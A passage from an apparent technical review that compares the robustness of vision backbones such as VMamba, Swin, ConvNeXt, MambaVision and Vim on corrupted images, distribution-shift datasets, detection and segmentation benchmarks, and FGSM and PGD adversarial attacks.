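| Model | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-T | 52.5 | 81.8 | 61.4 | 70.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 50.6 | 80.7 | 75.1 | 68.3 |
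| MambaVision-T | 104.7 | 77.0 | 59.7 | 68.2 |
| Swin-T | 70.2 | 89.5 | 66.4 | 96.1 |
| VMamba-S | 36.3 | 70.7 | 50.1 | 58.0 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 49.3 | 71.9 | 62.6 | 58.4 |
| MambaVision-S | 99.7 | 73.0 | 49.7 | 62.9 |
| Swin-S | 56.9 | 70.1 | 58.2 | 74.4 |
| VMamba-B | 48.0 | 71.2 | 45.4 | 57.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 52.8 | 67.9 | 59.3 | 56.3 |
| MambaVision-B | 88.0 | 68.8 | 43.4 | 56.7 |
| Swin-B | 53.7 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 82.1 |

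MambaVision does far worse on noise than VMamba, Swin and ConvNeXt. On Gaussian noise, MambaVision-T scores 115.3, which means it makes more errors than the reference model, ResNet-50. Swin-T scores 73.3, VMamba-T 56.8 and ConvNeXt-T 52.0. Because all scores are relative to the same reference, MambaVision-T makes about twice as many errors as VMamba-T, and MambaVision-S makes nearly three times as many as VMamba-S. MambaVision-B improves to 96.8 but is still far behind the other families.

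MambaVision ranks poorly on overall mCE because of noise. When all four kinds of noise are excluded, it has the lowest average corruption error of the four hierarchical families at the tiny size (66.6, against 69.0 for VMamba-T) and the base size (54.6, against 56.2 for VMamba-B), and comes second to VMamba at the small size. A user who expects fog or blur but little sensor noise might reasonably prefer MambaVision to ConvNeXt despite MambaVision's poor overall rank.

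Weather corruptions are the only family in which VMamba has a large and consistent lead over ConvNeXt, of 12 to 14 points at every size. The lead comes almost entirely from fog and frost. VMamba-T scores 87.5 on fog and 42.1 on frost, while ConvNeXt-T scores 113.7 and 64.1 (lower is better). On snow, the two models are within 0.3 points of each other.

These two types largely determine the overall result for the tiny and base models. Averaged over the other 17 types, VMamba-T scores 65.1 and ConvNeXt-T 65.0, while VMamba-B scores 55.0 and ConvNeXt-B 55.3. VMamba-S still leads by 4.7 points, mostly because it handles noise well. However, leaving out a model's best results always helps its rival. If JPEG compression and Gaussian noise were left out instead, the two types on which ConvNeXt-T does best relative to VMamba-T, VMamba-T's lead would grow from 2.5 to 3.8 points. The mCE difference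 between the tiny models is real in this test but depends heavily on which corruptions a user cares about.

The choice of reference model also makes the fog result look larger than it is. Scores are divided by ResNet-50's error, which looks unusually low on fog, as it does on contrast. ViT-T scored 312.26 on fog, and since its error can't exceed 100%, ResNet-50 misclassified at most 32% of the images, compared with about 54% in Hendrycks and Dietterich. VMamba-T's 26-point lead over ConvNeXt-T on fog therefore amounts to at most 8.4 fewer errors per 100 images.

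VMamba and Swin both have low error scores on frost, although Swin has no selective scan. Swin-T scores 47.8, much closer to VMamba-T than to ConvNeXt-T, and on spatter it does slightly better than VMamba-T (32.7 against 33.1). Frost and spatter damage only parts of an image, which is where a selective scan seemed most likely to help. But VMamba and Swin also both weight patches according to their content, which ConvNeXt does not, so content-dependent weighting is a more plausible common cause than scanning. This explanation is still incomplete, because MambaVision-T uses both attention and a scan but scores 57.7 on frost.

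VMamba and ConvNeXt perform similarly on blur. ConvNeXt-T does better than VMamba-T on glass blur (89.7% as many errors as ResNet-50, against 93.6%) and slightly better on motion and zoom blur, while VMamba-T is less than a point ahead on defocus blur. All four hierarchical families handle glass blur poorly, with models making 81.4% to 96.5% as many errors as ResNet-50.

**Digital corruptions.** ConvNeXt-T beats VMamba-T most clearly on JPEG compression, with an error of 69.8 against 82.3. ConvNeXt also leads on JPEG at the other two sizes, though by less at the base size. VMamba-T is slightly ahead on contrast and pixelation.

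Swin does unusually badly on JPEG compression and pixelation. Swin-T scores 144.3 on JPEG images, which means it makes 44% more errors than ResNet-50, and all three Swin models score above 100 on pixelated images. Without these two corruption types, VMamba-T's lead over Swin-T falls from 12.8 points to 9.0. VMamba-T still has the lower score on 15 of the other 17 types, all but fog and spatter. Its lead over Swin is therefore spread much more widely across corruption types than its lead over ConvNeXt.

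### Differences other than the token mixer

These scores are for complete networks, which differ in their first layers, normalisation and training as well as in how they mix tokens. Comparing all four families helps to rule out some explanations for the differences in scores.

To turn pixels into patches, the first layers of Swin and ConvNeXt cut the image into separate 4-by-4-pixel squares, while those of the newer VMamba and MambaVision apply two overlapping 3-by-3 convolutions. ConvNeXt-T does slightly better than VMamba-T on noise, and MambaVision-T does very badly, even though the overlapping convolutions might smooth out noise before it reaches the rest of the network. The 4-by-4 squares alone can't explain Swin's trouble with JPEG images either, because ConvNeXt uses the same squares and does well on JPEG.

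Normalisation is a more promising explanation for MambaVision's weakness. Swin, ConvNeXt and VMamba use layer normalisation, which rescales features with a mean and variance calculated from the input image. MambaVision's early convolutional stages use batch normalisation, as ResNet-50 does throughout. During testing, batch normalisation uses averages stored from the training images. Noise adds variation to the early features, so the stored averages no longer match them, and the mismatch carries into later layers.

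This would explain why noise affects MambaVision-T and ResNet-50 so similarly. Across the four kinds of noise, MambaVision-T's average score is 99.5, almost the same as ResNet-50's. Convolution in the early stages is unlikely to be the cause in itself, because ConvNeXt is convolutional throughout. One way to test the explanation would be to recalculate the stored averages on noisy images and see whether MambaVision's errors drop.

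The scan is a less likely cause. VMamba withstands noise well even though it uses scans in all its stages, while MambaVision uses them only in its last two. Kousar and Zia also found that disabling all of MambaVision-T's scan mixers lowers its clean accuracy by just 3.9 points, compared with 20.6 points for disabling all its attention mixers. Still, the scan can't be ruled out, because MambaVision's runs in only one direction while VMamba combines four paths, and a mixer that contributes little on clean images could do harm if noise distorts its output.

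Training matters because ImageNet-C is meant to test networks on corruptions they haven't seen before. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow standard augmentation and training with other distortions, as long as the test corruptions remain new. The recipes for Swin and ConvNeXt include random changes to contrast, brightness and colour, and VMamba's recipe comes largely from Swin's, so the corruptions that alter contrast, brightness and saturation are not entirely new to these models. Since VMamba and Swin share most of their recipe, training is a weaker explanation for the gap between them than for their gaps with ConvNeXt or MambaVision.

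Chance differences between training runs are harder to rule out. VMamba-B makes many more errors on noise than VMamba-S, although the two have similar designs, and Swin-S scores 66.8 on defocus blur while the larger Swin-B scores 81.5. These differences within a family are larger than many of the differences between families. Training each network several times would show how much of this variation is due to chance, but the studies tested published weights. Kousar and Zia note that they could not measure variation between training runs for MambaVision because only one set of weights is available per size.

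### Newer state-space backbones

Recent work has added little to this comparison, partly because researchers often choose other robustness tests. *RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) and *CLIMP* (2026) both evaluate newer Mamba-based image encoders on several ImageNet variants, including sketches, artistic renditions and difficult natural photographs, but neither lists ImageNet-C. Kousar and Zia ran MambaVision on corrupted images to check their findings about individual blocks, not to rank it against other model families.

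*MuonSSM* (2026) replaces the scan mixers in a tiny MambaVision with a modified state-space block, keeps the attention layers and patch embedding unchanged, and reports a significantly lower mCE on ImageNet-C. But if the scores from Malik and colleagues are right, MambaVision-T makes about twice as many errors as VMamba-T or ConvNeXt-T on Gaussian noise. A modified MambaVision could therefore beat the original by a wide margin and still make more errors than the other two models.

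## Does Vision Mamba beat a plain vision transformer trained in a similar way?

Vim largely copies the training of DeiT, a plain transformer, and makes fewer errors than DeiT on corrupted images at both the tiny and small sizes. It also beats DeiT-III, the same kind of transformer with a newer training recipe, but only at the tiny size. At the small size, the newer recipe improves the transformer's score slightly more than replacing its attention with scans does.

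### How closely Vim matches DeiT

Vim and DeiT are more closely matched than VMamba and Swin are. Vim and DeiT use the same patch size, keep a single resolution throughout, and have position embeddings and a class token. Their patch vectors also have the same length at each model size.

Du and colleagues pair Vim with DeiT because adversarial images made for one fool the other relatively often, which is also why they pair VMamba with Swin. Vim-S correctly classified 70.7% of the images made to fool DeiT-S, compared with 78.2% of those made to fool Swin-S.

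Still, Vim changes more than the mixer. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *Autoregressive Pretraining with Mamba in Vision* that a base-size ViT has 12 blocks, each with attention and an MLP, while Vim has 24 blocks with no MLP. Vim's blocks instead have a gate and a short convolution along the scan path. Vim also has more parameters than DeiT, with 7 million against 6 million at the tiny size and 26 million against 22 million at the small size.

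Vim also puts the class token in the middle of the sequence, while DeiT puts it at the start. Zhu and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 76.1% for Vim-T with the token in the middle and 75.2% with it at the start, so the placement accounts for 0.9 points of Vim-T's 3.9-point lead over DeiT-T on clean images.

Ren and colleagues built a closer match to ViT, called MambaMLP, with 12 blocks that each contain a scan mixer and an MLP. The base-size model has 85 million parameters, compared with ViT's 86 million. They tested robustness on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Real, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but not on ImageNet-C.

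Vim and DeiT have similar training recipes. Both use 300 epochs (passes through the training images), the AdamW optimiser, batches of 1,024 images and the same learning rate and weight decay. Unlike Vim, DeiT randomly skips layers during training, a technique called stochastic depth. The DeiT models compared here were trained without a teacher network, so distillation doesn't give them an advantage.

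### Vim against DeiT on corrupted images

Du and colleagues tested Vim and DeiT on ImageNet-C. Their scores are again most likely plain error rates.

| Model | Clean error (%) | Corrupted error (%) | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 27.8 | 53.6 | 25.8 |
| Vim-T | 23.9 | 46.9 | 23.0 |
| Vim-T, long sequence | 21.7 | 44.0 | 22.3 |
| DeiT-S | 20.2 | 41.2 | 21.0 |
| Vim-S | 19.5 | 38.9 | 19.4 |
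| Vim-S, long sequence | 18.4 | 37.5 | 19.1 |

Vim-T makes 6.7 fewer errors than DeiT-T per 100 corrupted images. Vim-T is also more accurate on clean images, and subtracting that lead leaves 2.8 points that better general accuracy can't explain. At the small size, Vim's lead on corrupted images is 2.3 points, or 1.6 after the same subtraction.

The long-sequence models help test whether errors build up along the scan path. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Vim for 30 more epochs with a patch starting every 8 pixels instead of every 16, so the patches overlap and their number grows from 196 to 729. If small errors accumulated at each step, corruption should be more harmful on a path almost four times as long, but it increases error slightly less than on the shorter path. This is only moderate evidence against accumulation, because the extra training or the overlap could have hidden it. Tian and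 colleagues found that overlapping patches made DeiT-S more robust to noise, JPEG compression, pixelation and changes in contrast and brightness.

### Adding DeiT-III and a second recurrent model

*Vision-LSTM* compares Vim with transformers trained by both recipes and with ViL, the recurrent model it introduces. ViL passes information between patches with an mLSTM, a recurrent unit that stores the content of earlier patches in a matrix. For each new patch, a forget gate shrinks the matrix and an input gate scales what the patch adds. The unit computes both gates from the new patch.

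Mamba's step size Δ controls both forgetting and writing, whereas the mLSTM in ViL has a separate gate for each. ViL also alternates its scan direction from block to block, while every Vim block scans in both directions. If Vim and ViL still differ from transformers in the same way, the cause is more likely to be something recurrent designs share than a detail of Mamba.

The mCE scores below use AlexNet as the reference. The last column estimates how much corruption adds to each model's error rate. For all three sizes of DeiT, the average error rate that Tian and colleagues report is about 0.78 times the mCE, so the estimate multiplies each mCE by 0.78 and subtracts the clean error.

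| Model | Token mixer | Epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Estimated increase in error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | attention | 300 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 26.6 |
| DeiT-III-T | attention | 820 | 76.2 | 65.0 | 26.9 |
| Vim-T | selective scan | 300 | 76.1 | 61.8 | 24.3 |
| ViL-T | mLSTM | 820 | 78.3 | 59.6 | 24.8 |
| DeiT-S | attention | 300 | 79.8 | 54.4 | 22.2 |
| DeiT-III-S | attention | 820 | 81.4 | 50.1 | 20.5 |
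| Vim-S | selective scan | 300 | 80.5 | 51.5 | 20.7 |
| ViL-S | mLSTM | 420 | 81.5 | 50.6 | 21.0 |
| DeiT-B | attention | 300 | 81.8 | 48.6 | 19.7 |
| DeiT-III-B | attention | 820 | 83.8 | 42.7 | 17.1 |
| ViL-B | mLSTM | 405 | 82.4 | 45.3 | 17.7 |

Vim-T's mCE is 3.2 points lower than DeiT-III-T's, and the two are comparable because the models have almost the same clean accuracy. ViL-T has the lowest mCE of the tiny models, partly because it is also the most accurate on clean images. Corruption adds about 27 points to the error of both tiny transformers and 24 to 25 points to that of the two recurrent models.

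This tiny-size result depends on a DeiT-III-T that *Vision-LSTM* trained itself. A poorly tuned copy would make Vim and ViL look better by comparison, but this one performed about as well as the original on image segmentation. Vim-T's size is a more plausible source of unfairness, since its extra million parameters make it about a sixth larger than DeiT-III-T, an advantage ViL-T doesn't have.

At the small size, the recurrent models no longer lead. DeiT-III-S's mCE is 1.4 points lower than Vim-S's, but it is also more accurate on clean images, and corruption raises both models' error by almost the same amount. The gap is also no larger than the difference between published scores for DeiT-T.

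At the base size, DeiT-III-B beats ViL-B by 2.6 points, mostly because of its higher clean accuracy. Vim-B has no score, but Zhu and colleagues report that its clean accuracy is 81.9%, only 0.1 points above DeiT-B, so Vim's lead on clean images nearly disappears as the models grow. Ren and colleagues had more trouble scaling Vim. Their Vim-B reached 81.2% and their larger Vim-L 81.0%, and training collapsed for the even larger Vim-H.

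### The effect of the training recipe

Changing the training recipe from DeiT to DeiT-III lowers mCE by 4.7 points at the tiny size, 4.3 at small and 5.9 at base. Replacing DeiT with Vim lowers it by 7.9 points at tiny and 2.9 at small. Changing the recipe therefore has about as large an effect as changing the architecture.

At the tiny size, switching from DeiT to Vim and switching to the DeiT-III training recipe each raise clean accuracy by about 4 points, but only the switch to Vim reduces the extra error that corruption causes. At the small size, both changes reduce it, by an estimated 1.7 points for the recipe and 1.5 for Vim. Vim's lead over DeiT-III disappears at this size because Vim's advantage over DeiT shrinks and the new recipe helps the larger transformer more.

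The new recipe comes from *DeiT III* (Touvron, Cord and Jégou, 2022), which changed the optimiser and the loss function. *Vision-LSTM* lists 820 epochs for the resulting models instead of 300. *DeiT III* also replaced DeiT's automatically designed image distortions with a simpler scheme, 3-Augment, which randomly picks greyscale conversion, inversion of bright tones or Gaussian blur for each training image.

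The blur used to train DeiT-III may give it an advantage on ImageNet-C, because it closely resembles defocus blur, one of the standard corruption types. Vim's published training recipe doesn't mention blur. Touvron and colleagues did not test on ImageNet-C, but they found that adding blur to colour changes and greyscale raised ViT-B's clean accuracy from 81.0% to 82.7%, so blur evidently helps with more than blurred images.

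DeiT-III also changes the transformer slightly by adding LayerScale, which multiplies the output of each attention or MLP layer by a learned factor for every channel. After training, these factors can be merged into the weights of the layer before them, so LayerScale affects how the network learns without adding a new kind of computation. It is therefore reasonable to count it as part of the training recipe.

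Vim-S and DeiT-III-S were trained differently. DeiT-III-S was trained for almost three times as long, and its training included blurred images, yet Vim-S lost about as much accuracy on corrupted images. Training Vim with the DeiT-III recipe might restore its lead.

ViL gives some idea of how Vision Mamba would compare with a similarly trained transformer, because its training recipe closely follows DeiT-III's. Both use 3-Augment and start training on smaller images before a short final phase at full size. ViL-T and DeiT-III-T also trained for equally long, which makes them the best-matched pair in the table. Corruption adds about 2 points less to ViL-T's error than to DeiT-III-T's. But ViL also has a convolution over neighbouring patches in two dimensions, which DeiT-III lacks, so the recurrence may not account for the whole difference.

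ViL-S and ViL-B do not beat DeiT-III when trained with a similar recipe, which suggests that Vim-S might not either. However, ViL-S and ViL-B were trained for only about half as long as the DeiT-III models. Doubling ViL-T's main training phase from 400 to 800 epochs raised its clean accuracy from 77.2% to 78.3%, so the larger ViL models might also have improved with more training.

The training recipe can make an even larger difference. Tian and colleagues list a modified DeiT-B with an mCE of 40.68, compared with 48.52 for the original. The parameter count is unchanged, so they probably modified the training. The modified model still uses attention, and it makes fewer errors than any model in the *Vision-LSTM* table.

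### Other kinds of pretraining

Researchers have also compared Mamba models with transformers after training them without class labels or on images with captions, though not on ImageNet-C.

*RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) compares a ViT, a bidirectional Mamba model like Vim and a transformer with linear attention, which has no softmax and needs less computation than standard attention. All three are base-size models with 85 to 88 million parameters, trained with DINO in nearly the same setup. DINO trains a network without labels by making its outputs for different crops of an image agree with those of a second, slowly updated copy. With the pretrained networks frozen and only a linear classifier trained on top, accuracy on clean images was 78.2% for the ViT, 78.1% for the Mamba model and 74.7% for the linear attention model.

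The Mamba model and the ViT were both 66.6% accurate on the matched-frequency version of ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. The ViT led by 1.2 points on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A and by 4.9 points on the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R. According to the text, the ViT had the highest accuracy overall, but the Mamba model was ahead on sketches, 27.6% to 25.5%. The linear attention model came last on every dataset, trailing the ViT by 3.3 to 5.8 points, close to its 3.5-point deficit on clean images.

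Supervised training gave the opposite result on ImageNet-R, where Vim-S beats DeiT-S by 44.8% to 41.9% in *Vision-LSTM*. So a lead under one training method doesn't guarantee a lead under another. The pretraining may not be the only cause of the reversal, though, because the DINO study also used larger models and Mamba-2, a later version of the scan.

*CLIMP* (2026) trains image and text encoders together on CC12M, a set of about 12 million captioned images, so that matching images and captions get similar vectors. Its image encoder is VMamba-B, which is not a plain backbone. The robustness tests cover ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-O, whose images show things outside the standard 1,000 classes.

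The best CLIMP model averages 35.2% over the five datasets, compared with 27.2% for an ordinary ViT-B. However, a ViT-B with rotary position embeddings, which encode the positions of patches relative to one another, averages 33.2%, closing three-quarters of the gap without any scanning. The remaining lead comes almost entirely from ImageNet-O, where the version of CLIMP with a Mamba-2 text encoder beats the rotary ViT by 9.7 points. On the other four datasets, they average 31.6% and 31.5% respectively.

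The text encoders differ as well. CLIMP uses Mamba language models, while the transformer baselines use LLaMA, a transformer language model. In a separate test on 28 image classification datasets, VMamba averaged 29.6% with its best Mamba text encoder. With LLaMA it averaged 26.1%, below the rotary ViT's 27.3% with the same text encoder.

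## Do the results hold for other distribution shifts, other tasks and adversarial attacks?

VMamba also outperforms Swin on artistic renditions, sketches, edited photographs and most tests of object detection and segmentation. Its advantage almost disappears on difficult natural photographs once the models reach base size, and Swin does better in one detection test. ConvNeXt performs about as well as VMamba on most of the classification tests. Results under adversarial attack depend heavily on model size and the attack.

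### Difficult photographs, renditions and sketches

ImageNet-A (difficult photographs), ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) and ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) test whether a model copes with unfamiliar content and style, rather than with artificial fog or noise. The table shows accuracy in per cent, so higher is better.

| Model | A, Du and colleagues | R, Du and colleagues | A, Malik and colleagues | R, Malik and colleagues | Sketch, Malik and colleagues |
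|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-T, v0 | 27.0 | 45.5 | 13.56 | 32.11 | 33.01 |
| VMamba-T, v2 | – | – | 12.08 | 32.05 | 33.99 |
| Swin-T | 21.2 | 41.2 | 8.93 | 28.52 | 29.24 |
| ConvNeXt-T | – | – | 10.48 | 32.53 | 33.96 |
| VMamba-S, v0 | 32.7 | 50.5 | 17.28 | 37.05 | 38.05 |
| VMamba-S, v2 | – | – | 16.45 | 35.75 | 36.98 |
| Swin-S | 32.6 | 44.8 | 15.72 | 31.93 | 31.97 |
| ConvNeXt-S | – | – | 14.43 | 35.57 | 37.16 |
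| VMamba-B, v0 | 35.4 (B*: 36.8) | 49.4 (B*: 51.4) | 18.88 | 37.33 | 38.24 |
| VMamba-B, v2 | – | – | 18.35 | 35.99 | 38.53 |
| Swin-B | 36.0 | 46.4 | 17.95 | 33.23 | 32.62 |
| ConvNeXt-B | – | – | 18.16 | 36.66 | 38.23 |

VMamba beats Swin on ImageNet-R at every size in both studies, by 3.0 to 5.7 points in Du and colleagues' study and by 2.8 to 5.1 points in Malik and colleagues' study. Its lead on sketches is at least as large for most models. In Du and colleagues' study, VMamba-B leads Swin-B by 3.0 points on ImageNet-R despite being slightly less accurate on clean images, so better general accuracy can't explain VMamba's advantage.

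On ImageNet-A, only the tiny VMamba has a clear lead. At base size, VMamba scores between 0.6 points below and 0.9 points above Swin, depending on the study and the weights.

Du and colleagues conclude that VMamba generalises better to unfamiliar data, but they compared it only with transformers. ConvNeXt does about as well as the newer VMamba on ImageNet-R and on sketches, where the two models are within 0.7 and 0.3 points of each other, respectively, at every size. On ImageNet-A, VMamba leads by 1.6 to 2.0 points at the two smaller sizes but by only 0.2 at base size.

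Malik and colleagues' appendix also reports results for both versions of VMamba. The newer version is more accurate on clean images at every size, but the older one is more accurate on ImageNet-A at every size and on ImageNet-R by 1.3 points at the small and base sizes. The redesign may have made VMamba slightly less robust to these shifts.

### Why the two studies' scores differ

Swin-T scores 21.2% on ImageNet-A in the study by Du and colleagues and 8.93% in the one by Malik and colleagues. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), which introduced ConvNeXt, reports 21.6% for Swin-T on ImageNet-A and 41.3% on ImageNet-R, close to the figures from Du and colleagues, but its 29.1% on sketches is close to the figure from Malik and colleagues. The two studies therefore disagree only on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

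Those two datasets cover only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while ImageNet-Sketch covers them all. *TailProp* (2026) describes the usual procedure for ImageNet-A, which scores a model only on its outputs for those 200 classes. Neither VMamba study reports its procedure, but Malik and colleagues probably let the models choose among all 1,000 classes. A model could then lose a point by naming one of the other 800, which would explain why scores fall on exactly these two datasets.

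If so, Du and colleagues' VMamba scores are comparable with the ConvNeXt scores in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*. ConvNeXt-T gets 24.2% on ImageNet-A and 47.2% on ImageNet-R, while VMamba-T gets 27.0% and 45.5%. ConvNeXt-B gets 36.7% and 51.3%, almost the same as VMamba-B with the better weights. This agrees with the near tie that Malik and colleagues reported.

### Vim and other plain models

Vim-T beats DeiT-III-T on ImageNet-C, but in *Vision-LSTM* it trails DeiT-III-T on ImageNet-A (9.6% to 11.7%), ImageNet-R (38.8% to 39.4%) and sketches (26.9% to 27.4%).

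At the small size, DeiT-III leads by 3.5, 1.8 and 2.9 points, all larger than its 0.9-point lead on clean images. Vim-S matches the older DeiT-S on ImageNet-A and beats it by about 3 points on the other two. So the training recipe again matters about as much as the choice between attention and scanning.

Transformers also do slightly better on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R after other kinds of pretraining. In *CLIMP*, the ViT with rotary position embeddings scores highest on both, while the models that use VMamba as the image encoder lead on sketches and ImageNet-V2. The label-free comparison in *RNN as Linear Transformer* gave a similar split. VMamba's large lead over Swin on ImageNet-R therefore doesn't reflect a general advantage of scanning over attention.

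### Edited backgrounds, sizes and positions

ImageNet-E changes one thing about a photograph at a time, such as the texture of the background or the size or position of the object. VMamba and ConvNeXt are within one point of each other on seven of the eight edits that Malik and colleagues list, at every size. The exception is a background whose texture an optimiser has made as confusing as possible:

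| Model family | T | S | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 76.88 | 78.52 | 80.44 |
| VMamba, v2 | 75.18 | 76.15 | 77.30 |
| MambaVision | 73.07 | 75.18 | 78.42 |
| Swin | 71.51 | 73.35 | 75.09 |
| VMamba, v0 | 70.38 | 73.39 | 73.90 |

ConvNeXt's lead over VMamba grows from 1.7 points for tiny models to 3.1 for base models. Swin trails both and also has trouble with small objects. At the smallest object size, Swin-T gets 79.39% right and VMamba-T gets 83.66%.

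The older VMamba does no better than Swin on the adversarial textures, but the newer VMamba beats Swin on every edit at every size. This is the reverse of the pattern on ImageNet-A. Both versions of VMamba scan along the same four paths, so the improvement must come from another part of the redesign or from differences in training.

ImageNet-B uses an image generator to repaint the background while leaving the object unchanged. The generator follows a caption, the name of the class, or a prompt for a colour or texture. MambaVision has the highest accuracy of the five families in 11 of the 12 comparisons (four kinds of background at three model sizes). In the other, ConvNeXt-B beats it on texture backgrounds, 91.4% to 90.6%.

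Most of MambaVision's leads are below one percentage point. All the scores are multiples of 0.1%, which suggests a test set of about 1,000 images, so a one-point lead would be about ten images. Swin trails by more. On coloured backgrounds, Swin-S gets 86.1%, compared with 90.9% for VMamba-S and 90.7% for ConvNeXt-S.

### Detecting and outlining objects

Malik and colleagues also tested these networks as backbones for object detection, where a model must draw a box around each object and name it. They attached each backbone to the same detector, Mask R-CNN, and compared VMamba, Swin and ConvNeXt at the tiny size and VMamba and Swin at the small size. They measured average precision (AP), which rises when a model finds more objects, places boxes more accurately and makes fewer false detections.

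VMamba-T and VMamba-S do best on most of COCO-O, which collects sketches, cartoons, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and scenes in bad weather. They average 41.1 and 42.2 AP. Every model does badly on tattoos. On COCO-C, which applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to detection images, even VMamba-T beats the larger Swin-S on most corruption types. All the models do very badly on glass blur and zoom blur.

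The results are similar for segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. Malik and colleagues corrupted 2,000 validation images from ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, and found that both VMamba models consistently outperformed the matching Swin models. But VMamba also scores higher on clean images in both tasks, so its higher scores under corruption, though useful in practice, don't establish that it loses less accuracy than Swin.

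A model's lead on clean images can disappear on COCO-DC, a set of 1,127 object detection images in which an image generator has changed the colour or texture of the background.

| Model | Original AP | Average AP, changed backgrounds | Small objects, original | Small objects, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-S | 70.9 | 56.20 | 51.7 | 29.05 |
| Swin-S | 69.1 | 56.70 | 43.7 | 28.45 |

VMamba-S scores 1.8 points above Swin-S on the original images but 0.5 points below it on the edited ones. At the tiny size, VMamba's lead over Swin falls from 3.0 points to about 0.2. Small objects account for much of VMamba-S's lost advantage, since it detects them far better than Swin-S in the original images but only slightly better in the edited ones.

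Swin-S's final half-point lead is too small to show that it is the better detector on these images, and VMamba-S still scores marginally higher on small, medium and large objects taken separately. VMamba-S's larger drop is harder to dismiss. It contrasts with the model's good results on ImageNet-B, where the backgrounds also changed colour and texture but the task was only to classify the main object.

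Not all scanning models do as well as VMamba on clean images in these tasks. In *RNN as Linear Transformer*, the ViT and the Mamba model classify ImageNet images almost equally well, but the ViT scores 5.2 points higher in ADE20K segmentation and 2.0 AP higher in detection.

### Aerial images from a different landscape

In segmentation, differences in the rest of the system can obscure the effect of the backbone. *A Controlled Benchmark of Visual State-Space Backbones with Domain-Shift and Boundary Analysis* (Wasalathilaka, Perera and colleagues, 2026) compares backbones with everything else fixed. Each started from ImageNet weights, fed the same small decoder and was trained for 50,000 steps with the same settings.

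They used LoveDA, a set of aerial images with seven kinds of land cover. They trained models on urban scenes and tested them on rural ones, and vice versa. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). Intersection over union is the area shared by the prediction and the correct answer, divided by the total area that either covers. It is calculated for each class and then averaged over the classes.

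| Backbone | Train and test on both | Urban to rural | Rural to urban |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-style convolutional encoder | 43.01 | 30.36 | 39.98 |
| UNetFormer-style transformer encoder | 48.61 | 34.56 | 44.84 |
| VMamba-T | 55.19 | 35.42 | 53.19 |
| VMamba-S | 55.66 | 40.62 | 53.52 |
| VMamba-B | 55.61 | 35.82 | 55.50 |
| MambaVision-T | 54.39 | 38.12 | 53.89 |
| MambaVision-S | 53.71 | 39.47 | 53.46 |
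| MambaVision-B | 55.17 | 40.24 | 51.96 |
| Spatial-Mamba-T | 45.56 | 33.10 | 45.30 |
| Spatial-Mamba-S | 46.54 | 29.72 | 43.71 |
| Spatial-Mamba-B | 48.03 | 35.23 | 46.55 |

Every VMamba and MambaVision model beats both baselines in both directions. From rural to urban, they beat the transformer encoder by 7 to 11 points, margins at least as large as most of those without a shift. From urban to rural, VMamba-T and VMamba-B beat it by only about one point.

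VMamba-S does about five points better than the other two sizes in that direction, which looks more like chance than an effect of size. Wasalathilaka and colleagues retrained three models with different random seeds and found standard deviations below 0.3 points on LoveDA, but they don't give a separate figure for the transfer tests.

Spatial-Mamba is also a state-space model, but it adds a step that combines the states of neighbouring positions. It does much worse, so a state-space backbone is evidently not enough for a good result. None of its three sizes matches the transformer encoder when there is no shift, and only the base model beats the encoder in both directions of shift.

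The baselines are also a weak test of VMamba. The transformer encoder has 16.2 million parameters, compared with VMamba-T's 27.6 million, and the benchmark includes neither Swin nor ConvNeXt. The results show that VMamba and MambaVision can transfer well between landscapes, but not whether they transfer better than the strongest alternatives.

Most errors lie along the borders between regions. VMamba-S scores 28.2 mIoU near a border and 59.1 elsewhere. Wasalathilaka and colleagues suggest that fixed scan paths make border errors worse when the landscape changes. They report border scores only for state-space backbones, so it is unclear whether convolutional and transformer encoders have the same problem.

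### Adversarial attacks

One of the simplest adversarial attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every pixel by a tiny amount in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the image, L is the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is), and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. The gradient ∇ₓL shows which way to change each pixel to increase the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a much stronger attack because it takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient at each one.

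The table shows accuracy under attack, with ε measured in brightness levels out of 255. The first column isn't comparable with the other two, because Malik and colleagues evidently attacked an easier selection of images.

| Model | FGSM, ε = 8, Malik and colleagues | FGSM, ε = 1, Du and colleagues | PGD, ε = 1, Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-T | 42.9 | 48.6 | 28.3 |
| Swin-T | 28.9 | 33.8 | 7.3 |
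| VMamba-S | 48.4 | 53.4 | 34.5 |
| Swin-S | 48.0 | 45.9 | 18.3 |
| VMamba-B | 51.2 | 53.9 | 33.8 |
| Swin-B | 54.8 | 49.8 | 21.6 |

VMamba-T is clearly ahead of Swin-T in all three columns. But under the larger one-step attack, the small models are nearly tied and Swin-B beats VMamba-B. ConvNeXt-B and VMamba-B both score 51.3%.

These one-step scores overstate the models' robustness. When Malik and colleagues ran PGD for 20 steps, accuracy fell to almost zero for every model at the same ε of 8, and no model stayed above 1% at an ε of 4. At an ε of 1, VMamba still beat Swin by 11.4 points for the tiny models and 3.0 for the base models, a smaller lead than Du and colleagues found. Du and colleagues used only five steps and the older VMamba, and either could explain the difference.

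Malik and colleagues also restricted PGD to either coarse or fine patterns in the image. Coarse patterns do little damage to the hierarchical and hybrid models. Even at ε = 16, VMamba, MambaVision, Swin and ConvNeXt keep about 90% accuracy or more, while the ViTs keep 46% to 77%. Fine patterns are far more harmful. At ε = 8, they reduce VMamba's accuracy to between 6% and 11%, below even the 16% of the older ResNet-50.

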